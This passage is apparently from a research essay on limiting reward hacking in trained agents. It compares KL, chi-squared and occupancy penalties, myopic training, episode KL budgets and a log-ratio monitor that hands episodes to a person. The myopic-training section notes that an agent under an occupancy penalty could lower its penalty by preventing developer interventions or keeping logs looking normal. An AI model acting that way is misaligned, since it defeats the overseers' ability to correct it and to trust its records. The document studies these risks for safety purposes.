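| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
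| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

In the glucose task, neither action penalty improved on the reference policy, while the occupancy penalties achieved most of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the occupancy penalties achieved only a small part of the corresponding improvement. The chat task has one action per episode, so action and occupancy penalties are the same there, and the advantage of chi-squared over KL is small.

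The researchers chose each coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally can't do. None of the four tasks with several actions used a language model.

An occupancy penalty is also harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original method trained this network too little, so its agents still reached some situations that the reference policy rarely or never visited. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced those visits.

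Liu and colleagues also replace the lower bound with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the training reward. In the example with a divergence of 2, this raises the guaranteed gain only from 0.19 to 0.20. Across their tasks, the resulting agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with the original method. But their guarantee for the discriminator improves only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error can take 16 times as much data. In two simulations the discriminator flagged no unfamiliar situations, and the researchers could not rule out that it had missed some.

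### Does an occupancy penalty fit myopic training?

The situations an agent visits depend on its earlier actions, so the full occupancy penalty has to assign later penalties back to those actions. This gives the agent a reason to care about the future, just as assigning back later KL penalties does. The agent benefits from keeping its future situations similar to the reference policy's, and it may do so in unwelcome ways. If its behaviour makes developers intervene more often than they did with the reference policy, the situations that follow are penalised. The agent can then reduce the penalty either by behaving better or by preventing the interventions. If the discriminator works from a log, the agent can also reduce the penalty by keeping the log looking normal.

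A myopic version is possible, but it does something different. The ratio that Laidlaw and colleagues penalize splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} = \frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The agent has already reached situation $s$, so its current action can't change the first factor. If training penalizes each action only for its own departure from the reference policy, that factor only scales an ordinary penalty on the action. The agent then has no reason to avoid unfamiliar situations, but it has to act more like the reference policy once it is in one.

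This would slow the alarm agent's drift. After 1,000 actions, a threshold 100 notches up is about 145 times as common under the trained agent as under the reference policy, so the penalty there is about 145 times as strong. The penalty pushes the agent back to equal moves up and down, which stops the climb but doesn't reverse it. It doesn't protect against damage done by the first step into an unfamiliar situation.

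The guarantee doesn't fully carry over, because it relies on the approver being accurate in the situations the reference policy visits, and a myopic agent may be in different situations by its fiftieth action. A developer would have to recheck the approver on situations from the agent's recent episodes. The approver could also give lower approval to actions that seem likely to lead to unfamiliar situations. This keeps the foresight in the approval, as MONA does, but it works only as well as the approver can predict where actions will lead.

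### A KL budget for the whole episode

The other way to stop small departures from adding up is to limit their total. With a budget of 0.02 nats per episode, the probability of any event in the episode can rise by at most 10 percentage points, however many actions there are. If the database agent spreads this budget evenly over 50 actions, the chance that it takes the shortcut on any one action rises only from 1 to 1.3 percent, and the chance that it does so at least once in the episode rises from 39 to 48 percent.

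A fixed $\beta$ does not limit the total divergence over an episode, which keeps growing with the number of actions. For small departures, the divergence per action is inversely proportional to the square of $\beta$, so an episode with 100 times as many actions needs a $\beta$ ten times as large to keep the same total.

Dividing the KL budget equally among actions in advance is compatible with myopic training, since no action affects another's allowance. But it leaves too little for the occasional action where the agent should depart sharply because the reference policy is badly wrong. Letting the agent carry over unused nats solves this, but full-horizon training then rewards saving them for an exploit, as it does with a lifetime budget. A myopic agent gets no credit for saving, so it uses the budget on whatever earns approval first and may have nothing left when a departure would be worthwhile.

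Developers can also track the total without making it part of the training objective. They add up the log-ratios of the actions taken so far and hand the episode to a person if the sum passes a limit. A limit of 4.6 nats would interrupt at most 1 percent of episodes under the reference policy, whatever their length, because the probability that the sum ever reaches $x$ nats under that policy is at most $e^{-x}$. In the database example, each shortcut adds 1.61 nats and every other action subtracts 0.04. The trained agent's sum averages 2.06 nats after 50 actions, so it would usually stay below the limit, but after 200 actions it averages 8.3 nats.
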